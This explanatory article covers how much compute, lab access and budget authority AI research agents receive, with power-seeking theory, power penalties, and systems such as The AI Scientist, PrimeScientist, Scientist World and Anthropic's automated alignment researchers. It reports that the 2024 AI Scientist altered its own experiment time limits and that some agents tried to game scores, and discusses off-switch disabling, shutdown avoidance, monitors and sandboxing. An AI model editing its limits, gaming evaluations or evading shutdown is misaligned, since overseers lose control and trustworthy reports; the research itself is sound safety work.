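# Compute, laboratory access and hiring authority for AI systems that direct research

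## What a research director controls and why AI safety asks about it

A principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads a funded research project and is responsible for its conduct, finances and safety. In an ordinary university laboratory, the PI decides how to spend the grant, whose jobs run first on the computing cluster, who uses the microscope and when, which samples and datasets the group uses, and what each student and technician works on. The PI can usually hire within the budget. Much of the job is managing scarce resources. The PI also has legal duties under funding and safety rules.

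An AI research director is an AI system that decides which experiments or projects a research program pursues, as well as how to carry them out. It needs compute, instrument time, materials, money and the cooperation of people or other AI systems. Whoever supplies these can set strict or loose terms. AI safety researchers care about the terms because control over resources helps with almost any goal, harmless or harmful. They ask whether an AI can do ambitious research without gaining general power.

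### Permission, allocation and enlargement

A student who has booked four hours on a microscope has *permission to use* it, meaning the right to run approved kinds of work on a resource. The PI who divides the group's weekly hours among the students has *authority to allocate*, the right to divide a granted resource among projects or collaborators. If the hours run out, the PI has to ask the department head for more. The department head can buy a second microscope and so has *authority to enlarge*, the right to obtain more of a resource than the original grant provided.

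The size of a grant is a poor guide to which of these rights come with it. An AI system with a small budget that it can spend on whatever experiments it likes has more discretion than one running on a very large amount of compute that a person has already assigned to one approved job.

### AI scientist systems and cloud laboratories

"AI scientist" is a loose term. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies it to an autonomous or semi-autonomous agent that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out research from end to end with minimal human supervision. (An agent here is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps toward a goal.) Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape*, an online catalogue of 65 systems, includes any system that takes meaningful initiative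 in at least one of hypothesis generation, experiment design and analysis. Some of the systems work entirely in software. Others, especially in chemistry and materials science, run a closed loop on physical equipment, using the results of each round of experiments to design the next. Both definitions describe intellectual work, and a system can meet either one without being a research director, because a person may still choose its projects and pay for every experiment.

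A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory whose instruments customers run remotely through software. The customer submits a protocol as structured instructions, the laboratory's machines and staff carry it out, and the customer receives the data. Because the instructions are text or code, an AI system can write them as readily as a person can, and it doesn't need its own robot. An account initially gives the customer permission to use the instruments, but the operator still owns them and can decide which protocols to accept.

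Access of this kind matters more as hypotheses become cheaper to produce. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the cost of producing one more hypothesis is heading toward zero, while the cost of testing it in the physical world is not. Software can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to make and measure the promising ones. In drug development, they cite an estimate of about $2.6 billion to bring a new molecule to market and a long-run trend of the inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug doubling roughly every nine years. Human researchers already compete for funding, laboratory access and talent. The paper proposes an economy in which people and AI agents negotiate over and trade these resources. This would give AI systems authority to allocate resources, and an agent that can trade may also be able to increase its own holdings.

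### What "power" means here

In this debate power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whatever the present goal happens to be. Money is the usual example. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts resources, information and improvements to an agent's own thinking as forms of it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into a formula. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. The reward function stands for the agent's goal. The power of a state *s* is

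$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is one possible goal, and V\* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect starting from *s* under that goal. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. 𝔼 is an average over many possible goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

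For example, suppose each state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state always receives that state's reward, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

The formula assumes an agent that always finds the best course of action, which no real system does. Anyone could pick the winning lottery ticket through some sequence of choices, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues therefore replace the best behaviour with the best behaviour the agent knows of. Under this definition, an instrument that an AI system cannot operate adds nothing to its power. Learning how the world works does add to its power, which is awkward for research because such learning is its purpose.

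### The power-seeking theorem and its limits

Researchers worried that AI systems might seek power long before anyone formalised the idea. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the whole planet into computers to help with the proof. The machine's goal is purely a research goal, and the danger comes from how much compute it seeks.

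Turner and colleagues prove a result about when such behaviour is optimal. It applies to a choice between two actions when the futures open after one include a relabelled copy of all the futures open after the other. The two sets of futures must also be suitably separate, so that the agent can reach them only by choosing between these actions at this point. If the rewards in any reward function are then reshuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer. This is what "most" means in the claim that most goals make it optimal to keep options open. A related result covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time. They tend not to end up in any one particular state that they could stay in forever. Shutdown is such a state, so they tend to avoid it.

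The conditions are strict. The environment must have finitely many states and the required symmetry, and the agent must see the full state and act optimally. The paper notes that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. Its claim that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture. Even within the model, seeking more power is not always optimal. In one small example, the action leading to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

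Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also questions what follows from the theorem. He points out that although money would help with many of his goals, it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he has other values as well. His strongest objection is that counting reshuffled goals only shows how agents with different goals would behave, and nobody trains AI systems by shuffling rewards at random. He also offers a counterexample in which the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters. The same counting argument then implies that most agents will enter the network, so either the threat is easy to fix or the counting argument is a poor guide to how agents will behave.

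These objections apply most strongly to the claim that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. They don't refute the more modest claim that a system with a research goal will often do better with more compute or instrument time, and so has some reason to get it. *SysAdmin* (2026), which introduces a test for power-seeking in AI models, applies the term to acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". In the test, the model plays a system administrator who should have only the access the job requires. People can specify that access in advance for a routine job, but often can't for an open research problem, so a request for another thousand hours of compute may be overreach or good science.

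### The power penalty

A power penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers its score when an action changes or increases its power. The best-known version is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, designed for a slightly different problem. Designers often write down the wrong reward function and correct it later, but a factory robot may have broken expensive equipment by then. If the robot stays able to pursue many other goals, it will probably stay able to pursue the right one after the correction. In place of the original reward the agent maximises

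$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.
- *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are auxiliary goals, which the agent has no instruction to pursue. They serve as measuring sticks.
- *Q* is attainable value: how much of an auxiliary goal the agent could achieve from then on, if it took action *a* now and afterwards did its best at that goal.
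- ∅ is the action of doing nothing, so each difference compares acting with not acting.
- Scale(*s*) is, in the main version, the total attainable value of the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. Dividing by it keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.
- λ is the weight of the penalty. At zero the agent ignores it.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters when an agent expects people to switch it off. Disabling the switch raises its attainable value for nearly every goal compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize this. The bars also stop a gain on one auxiliary goal from cancelling a loss on another, so the penalty can be large even when average power stays the same.

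In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent had to complete a simple task while avoiding side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. An ordinary learning agent failed three of the five. The full version of the method passed all five, with λ at 0.67 and 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. A variant that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch, as expected from the argument above. A version that looked only one step ahead failed the same test, because most of the benefit of disabling the switch came later.

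The agent's behavior depended heavily on the penalty weight, λ. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which cut every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty equal to λ. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished its task. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applied the method to more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules. These environments are still far simpler than a laboratory with a budget and a staff.

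### Whether good research needs power

If valuable research requires power, a power penalty rules it out along with dangerous research. Otherwise, the penalty may do little harm.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and a co-author of the power-seeking theorem, was somewhat pessimistic about impact measures in 2019. The online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* quotes him doubting that any such measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI able to do useful things. He expected the usefulness to suffer. Another contributor argued that it might, because real actions change countless things that nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, and randomly chosen auxiliary goals would mostly measure those changes. The penalty would then fall on harmless and harmful actions alike. The contributor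 suggested choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about, which gives up some of the independence from human values but may still be easier than teaching a machine human values in full.

More resources do not always improve results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that if an agent gains extra options without giving anything up, and its existing options keep their value, the best result it could achieve cannot get worse but may not improve. An AI chemist with enough instrument time to test every candidate on its list gains nothing for that task from a second instrument.

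The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it does not penalize an agent for holding resources that people have already granted and that it would keep if it did nothing. It would penalize the agent for trying to get more, and for spending the grant to the extent that the money could have served the auxiliary goals. Whether a penalty would stop a research director from doing its job therefore depends on how people divide the work. A system that proposes experiments for a funded laboratory to run has less need to gather resources than one that must raise money and hire staff. It is harder to limit the power that a research director can gain from its own discoveries.

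Real systems offer some evidence about how much authority good research requires, a question that general argument does not settle. The useful questions about each system are what people granted it (permission to use, authority to allocate or authority to enlarge, and over which resources), who made the grant, who could increase it, and what people kept for themselves. People might keep the choice of problem, the hiring, the right to stop the work, or an approval gate, which is a point where work stops until a person approves it.

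## Research agents working within a fixed compute budget

Machine learning experiments run entirely on computers, without reagents or technicians, so their main resource is compute, meaning processor time to run the experiment and language-model usage for the agent that designs it. Companies usually price that usage by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. People can measure and cap both, which makes this the simplest setting for testing how well an AI system divides a budget it has no authority to enlarge.

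### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist in 2024 with researchers from the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It was an early attempt to automate machine learning research from the first idea to the finished manuscript. A second version followed in 2025, and *Nature* published a paper on the system in 2026. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe four phases:

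1. The user names a subfield of machine learning. The system builds up an archive of research ideas within it, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. It then searches the literature and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.
2. The system writes code and runs experiments. In the older mode it starts from a working program that people supply. In the newer mode it writes its own program and explores many variations as a tree. It gets a first version running, tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments, and finally removes components one at a time to see what each contributed. The best result from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.
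3. The system fills in a conference paper template section by section, with up to 20 rounds of searching for work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) put the cost at about $15 per paper, mostly language-model fees. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), seven manuscripts cost $42, or $6 each, using simpler experiments. Five of the twelve ideas failed. The test also took about 25 hours of human work, not counting installation, so the fees were a small part of the total cost.

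People set the limits on these agents' experiments. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an environment where the system could rewrite its experiment code but each run had a hard-coded time limit. The 2024 system altered some of its own experiment time limits, and its makers recommended strict sandboxing, which means isolating a program from everything it does not need. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) ran the second version for comparison and set how large its search tree should grow at each stage. A similar system, *CodeScientist* (2025), was limited to $10 and six hours per experiment and spent $4.23 on average. An expert picked the 50 ideas it tested.

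The AI Scientist had some authority to allocate compute within its limits, since it chose which ideas to develop and which variations to extend. For the system's best-known result, Yamada and colleagues took back part of that authority by picking the most promising outputs at each stage. They submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. No one had edited the manuscripts or the code. One manuscript received an average reviewer score of 6.33, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

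Yamada and colleagues also found that the system's own automated reviewer rated manuscripts higher when the tree search could run more experiments. This reviewer's overall accuracy is close to that of human reviewers, but it is more lenient. It accepted 45% of the papers from 2017 to 2024 that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in a comparable study accepted 17%. The higher ratings are fairly clear, but it is less clear that more compute produced better science.

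### PrimeScientist

A principal investigator with one month of funding left should choose experiments differently from one with three years left. The AI Scientist's tree search chooses the next experiment by a rule that doesn't depend on the remaining budget. PrimeScientist, a system from the University of California San Diego and Johns Hopkins University, takes the remaining budget into account in every choice.

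Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, treat research as a sequential decision problem, which is a series of choices where each one affects what is possible later. They write the situation before choice *t* as

$$X_t=(x,\;\mathcal{P}_t,\;\mathcal{H}_t,\;B-U_t)$$

- *x* is the research task.
- 𝒫ₜ is the set of plans available so far.
- ℋₜ is the record of earlier plans, results and costs.
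- *B* is the total budget and *U*ₜ is the amount already spent, so the last term is what remains.

The system can write or revise plans, carry out a plan, or stop. It may not know how much of its compute budget an action will use until the action is over. The objective is to maximize the expected quality of the system's best result by the time it stops. Planning and experiments draw on the same budget, so using more tokens to plan a better experiment leaves fewer for running it.

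Two agents do the work, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5 in the main tests. The *reflector* writes plans. The *executor* takes one plan, writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results. A run goes as follows:

1. The reflector drafts a first plan from the task description.
2. The executor carries it out, and the benchmark's evaluator scores the outcome.
3. The reflector reads the score and the logs and proposes up to three new plans, each a modification of the one just tested. They become branches of a tree.
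4. A selection rule picks a plan somewhere in the tree. If nobody has tested that plan, the executor runs it. If it already has a score, the reflector proposes further variations on it.
5. Each new score updates the averages of the branches it belongs to. The system drops a plan that scores more than 0.05 below its parent branch.
6. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

The selection rule gives each tested branch *v* a weight, and the chance of choosing the branch is proportional to the weight:

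$$w(v)=Q(v)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\min\!\left(\frac{1}{r},\,10\right)$$

*Q*(*v*) is the branch's average score, between 0 and 1, and *r* is the fraction of the budget remaining. For an untested branch, the rule uses an estimate that combines the parent's score with the reflector's forecast.

Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.6 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, α is 1 and the system picks the better branch 60% of the time. This rises to 69% with half the budget left and 98% with a tenth left. Exploring is more useful early on because the results can inform more of the later experiments.

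The designers wrote this rule in advance. The executor gets no instructions about the remaining budget, and the reflector gets no rule for spending it. The language model supplies the options, and a short formula that people can read and change therefore determines much of the allocation.

The budget in the main tests was 1.5 million tokens per task, counting everything that both agents read and wrote. It did not count elapsed time or processor hours, so an experiment that trained a network all day would use no more of the budget than a quick one if the agents handled the same amount of text. The system starts nothing new once it has used up the budget, but the last action can run past the limit, and a single round of planning can take 0.1 to 0.3 million tokens.

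### PrimeScientist against AutoResearch

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, giving both the same token budget. AutoResearch is a simpler program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. Its one agent always edits the current best version of a program, runs it, and keeps the change if the score improves. In FIRE-Bench, agents try to rediscover findings from published AI papers, while most AutoLab tasks involve making programs run faster.

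| Test | Average score, PrimeScientist | Average score, AutoResearch | Attempts per task, PrimeScientist | Attempts per task, AutoResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE-Bench, 12 tasks, one run each | 0.774 | 0.702 | 13.3 | 27.0 |
| AutoLab, 8 tasks, one run each | 0.482 | 0.443 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| AutoLab, 6 tasks, three runs each, smaller model and budget | 0.436 | 0.436 | 21.6 | 28.4 |

The paper's main claim is a 10.3% higher average score on FIRE-Bench with 50.6% fewer attempts. Much of the gain in score comes from a single task, and without that task the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. FIRE-Bench runs were also capped at 30 attempts per task. AutoResearch reached the cap on four of the twelve tasks, so it may have had tokens left on those. On the eight AutoLab tasks, the whole advantage comes from one task on which AutoResearch scored zero. The repeated runs are the most reliable of the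 three comparisons, and they show equal scores with about a quarter fewer attempts.

Making fewer attempts with the same number of tokens saves experiments but not tokens, and this budget does not count experiments. The saving matters little on a task where each attempt takes minutes, but it would matter a great deal if each attempt trained a large model.

Planning uses compute that a small budget may not be able to spare. In one set of AutoLab runs, planning took 38% of the tokens. On a task about speeding up a data store, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 against AutoResearch's 0.52 with a budget of 250,000 tokens. By a million tokens, it had pulled ahead, 0.57 to 0.54. On another task, it did not lead at any of the four budgets tested.

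Yu and colleagues also replaced the selection rule while keeping everything else the same. Across eight tasks, the budget-aware rule averaged 0.598, compared with 0.563 for always choosing the highest-scoring branch and 0.546 for choosing at random. These gaps are modest for single runs. AutoResearch averaged 0.584 on the same tasks, higher than either of the cruder rules, so a tree of alternative plans didn't help without a sensible way of choosing among them.

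### Scientist World

PrimeScientist checks its budget inside the same loop that runs the agents, which is enough for one task on one machine. When many agents share a computing cluster, an agent that exceeds its budget takes compute from the others, so the people running the cluster need a limit that works whatever the agents do.

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, faced this problem at Princeton University. Their project, Scientist World, turns published AI papers into research tasks. Agents called builders reproduce a paper's method and package it with data and a scoring system, and other agents then try to beat the method. The first release covers 1,000 papers. Each build can take hundreds of turns with nobody watching, so the designers split the infrastructure into four parts:

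- **Hive** is the pool of processors. It accepts a job, finds a free machine, runs the job and records what happened.
- **Nexus** keeps the accounts. Each attempt at a paper has a total budget in GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of processor that trains most AI models), a cap on how much it can use at once, a list of permitted machine types and a time limit for each job.
- **Swarm** coordinates the runs. It tracks how far each paper has got, decides which builder works on it next, and passes on the results so far.
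- **Worker** connects the AI model to the rest. It runs the agent inside a container, an isolated environment that hides the cluster's other files.

To run an experiment, an agent writes a short file stating how many GPUs it needs and ends its turn. Swarm converts the file into a request, which Nexus rejects if it exceeds the budget or breaks any other limit. Otherwise, Hive runs the job. During a long job, Nexus periodically shows the agent the latest logs so that it can cancel a run that is clearly failing. When the job ends, Nexus counts the time against the project's budget and puts the logs in the agent's workspace, and Swarm wakes the agent for another turn. Once the budget is used up, the agent is told to submit no more jobs and finish with what it has.

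Under this arrangement, the agent still decides which experiments to run, how large to make them and when to give up on one, but it can't start a job itself or change its own account. A budget that exists only in a prompt, or a time limit in code that the agent can edit, as in the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, works only if the agent respects it. An agent in Scientist World would have to escape its container or find a flaw in Nexus to spend more than its share. Agents have done similar things in other settings, so the separation makes overspending much harder but doesn't rule it out.

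Nexus's fixed budget covers GPU-hours but not language model usage. The median paper used 28 million input tokens, and when Worker reaches the usage cap on one model, it automatically switches to another.

They also automated most of the choice of projects. A language model rated the quality of papers from a pool of 124,816 and estimated how hard the better ones would be to reproduce. A formula then ranked the candidates, favouring good papers that needed little compute to reproduce. People chose the formula and the size of the budget but did not review individual papers.

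Each paper could use up to 70 GPU-hours, but the median paper used 0.4, so most builders had little reason to want more. Lu and colleagues also tested how well different models could improve on the papers, using ten tasks and the same compute budget for every attempt. The number of compute hours used explained almost none of the variation in scores. This is consistent with good ideas mattering more than using more compute, but the ten tasks were among those in the collection that needed less compute. The result is about how much of an adequate budget an agent uses, and a larger cap might still help on harder problems.

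### What a larger budget buys

Some problems use up the whole budget. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty and interest. To solve one, an AI system must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a cap of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

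A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in a run that cost roughly $20,000, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
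|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These runs are not a controlled comparison, because the budget per attempt, the number of attempts and the agent set-up all changed together. Epoch AI does not count the extra attempts towards the model's score. Problems 548 and 571 were each solved in only one of three attempts, so the extra attempts may have mattered as much as the extra money. Most of the other problems had between two and five attempts each, 172 in all, and none succeeded.

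At face value, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each, counting the failures, and the other three about $67,000 each. The second figure probably overstates the cost of new results, because some of the money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again. Even so, the extra spending produced far fewer solutions per dollar. The results under the $300 cap also don't measure what AI could do in general. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI.

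In the benchmark run, the tool that showed the agent its remaining budget undercounted spending. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually spent $545 to $572. When an attempt's true spending reached $300, the tool had counted only about $160, and the model paced its work by the wrong figure. Epoch AI later corrected the scores and excluded a solution to problem 1, which dates from 1931, because it had cost $405, over the $300 limit.

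The results also bear on whether ambitious research requires power. Working in a container with no network access, a snapshot of 476,000 mathematics papers and a few hundred dollars, the agent settled questions that, by Bloom's criterion, would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. However, Bloom chose the problems and Epoch AI fixed the spending on each, so the agent did not direct the research. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which is the harder part of much mathematical research.

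### Moving money between problems

The Erdős budget was divided into separate budgets of $300 for each of 68 problems, so the agent could not give up on a hopeless problem and move its money to a promising one. The cheapest solutions to the five solved problems add up to $1,586, so a single shared budget of $20,000 could have covered all five if the agent could tell which problems to fund. The 172 failed attempts show that wrong guesses can be expensive.

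An agent needs some sign of progress to make that judgement. PrimeScientist gets one after every attempt, because a program that runs 20% faster scores higher than one that runs 10% faster. An agent working on a Lean proof may think it is close, but the proof only passes or fails, so no outside score confirms this until the proof is complete. A rule like PrimeScientist's would have little information to use on the Erdős problems unless someone first found a reliable way to score partial proofs.

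On tasks that give frequent scores and have enough budget to cover the planning, current agents can match a simple baseline with fewer experiments, and sometimes beat it. This is useful but fairly modest evidence that they can allocate compute well. Even a highly skilled agent could not have produced the $617 solution to problem 571 under a $300 cap. Someone with authority to enlarge the budget had to decide that another attempt was worth the money without knowing whether it would work.

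## AI researchers using company compute at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that develop AI models have far more compute than the university groups behind PrimeScientist and Scientist World, and they have begun to let their own models use it for research. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which people chose the problem and copies of its Claude models chose the experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI also released figures on how much of their everyday research AI agents now do. The accounts of the two studies describe the agents' resources in detail, but the figures on everyday research give much less information about who controls the compute.

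### Weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic's first experiment, from April 2026, concerned a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People train today's models partly by judging their answers. If models become better than people at a task, those judgements will contain mistakes, and the models may learn them. Nobody can yet test this on a superhuman system, so researchers substitute a weak model for the human judge and a stronger model for the superhuman one. The weak model labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from the labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong supervision, and they want to know how much better than the weak model the strong model can become.

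The measure of success is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{student}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}}-P_{\text{weak}}}$$

- *P*(weak) is the weak teacher's accuracy.
- *P*(student) is the strong model's accuracy after it has learned from the weak teacher's labels.
- *P*(ceiling) is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels.

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. If it reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.5. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

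### What each copy of Claude had

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Both the teacher and the student were small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so a training run took less than two hours. Each copy of Claude had:

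- a sandbox of its own, where it could write and run code
- compute to train the small models, with helper programs and working code for several older methods
- a forum where the copies posted findings and read each other's
- a storage system for sharing code
- access to a scoring server, which compared submitted predictions with the correct answers and returned a PGR.

The team kept the correct answers out of the sandboxes and stored important logs outside them, so that no copy could delete the logs by accident.

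People chose the problem, the two models, the datasets, the measure and the number of copies. They also gave each copy a different and deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining what happens inside a model) or changing how much weight each training example gets. Each copy then decided what to test and what to abandon, and nobody had to approve individual experiments. The copies therefore had authority over how to use their compute, but none of their listed tools would have let them obtain more. Wen and colleagues report the total cost but no compute limit for each copy, so it is hard to tell how tight the budget was.

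The starting directions made a large difference. In a separate run, nine copies without them soon settled on a few similar approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that this group made much less progress, although it still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. Giving nine agents nine vague directions took people very little work and was probably their most valuable allocation decision.

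More detailed instructions led to worse results. During development, the team tried a fixed workflow in which the agent proposed ideas, wrote a plan, wrote the code and so on. It did worse than no workflow. Without one, the copies often ran a quick test of an idea's main assumption, using little compute, before starting full training. A long list of specific ideas, written by Claude in advance, also gave much worse results than the vague directions.

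Wen and colleagues also came to prefer letting the agent choose its next experiment over using an automatic search rule that looks only at scores. An idea can score badly because of one wrong setting, which an agent that reads the training logs can fix, while the rule would drop the idea. PrimeScientist combines the two approaches by having a language model read the logs and a formula pick the branch. Wen and colleagues drew all their observations about workflows from development runs and did not test them at full scale.

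### A score of 0.97 against 0.23

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies then reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time in total, which cost about $18,000 for model usage and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

The copies received the team's code for the older methods, so they could build on the researchers' week of work. They were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers had only tuned existing ones. The copies could submit unlimited predictions to the scoring server. When an agent sees hundreds of test scores and keeps the best method, its final score is partly due to luck and to fitting that particular test. Nobody knows what the two researchers would have achieved with $18,000 and as many attempts. Some agents in this experiment and the August follow-up also tried to game the score,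 and the teams excluded the attempts they caught.

A more useful test is to try the methods on new datasets. The researchers did this with two of them, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method works in four steps:

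1. Ask the strong model for its own opinion of each training example, in several different wordings.
2. Estimate how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong.
3. Combine the two into a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then use the improved student to correct them again.

On Sonnet 4, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. The model's judgments of the production data gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those judgments was too simple, but had not yet tried a better one. Anthropic's shorter account describes the method as the agents' most effective, but in the full account its PGR in the original experiment was 0.78, well below the best.

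### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied similar agents to problems researchers already knew how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehavior and asked agents to train each one out of a small open model.

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
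| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | states something it privately represents as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
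| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions for an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

The last column resembles PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. On each benchmark, the gap closed is

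$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the model's score before the new training. The overall result is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which means multiplying the *n* results together and taking the *n*th root. Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of only 0.43, and a single zero brings the whole score to zero. To do well, a method has to help on every benchmark.

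Each run began with four agents that searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel, each repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, ranks a few possible methods and writes a short paper describing its choice.
2. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves or rejects it.
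3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a type of GPU used in data centres.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

A run ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped improving. Each run trained about 150 methods for half an hour each, using roughly 75 GPU-hours, close to the 70 that Scientist World allowed for one paper. The agents decided which methods to try, but they couldn't train a promising one for longer, so they had less authority to allocate compute than the copies in the April experiment.

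The monitor is an automated approval gate. People wrote the rules, which banned the use of benchmark data, training data copied from Claude or another leading model, and data from any model larger than the one in training. Claude then applied the rules to each experiment. The scoring program rejected any method without approval, and the agents had to apply again if they changed the code after approval. The agents also could not open a separate user account that held one further benchmark for each failure.

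On these hidden benchmarks, the best method for each failure beat the untrained model in all ten cases. The team also tried one selected method per failure on a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size, and the gains held. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but instruction following still got worse in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Their check missed this because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model is as capable as before.

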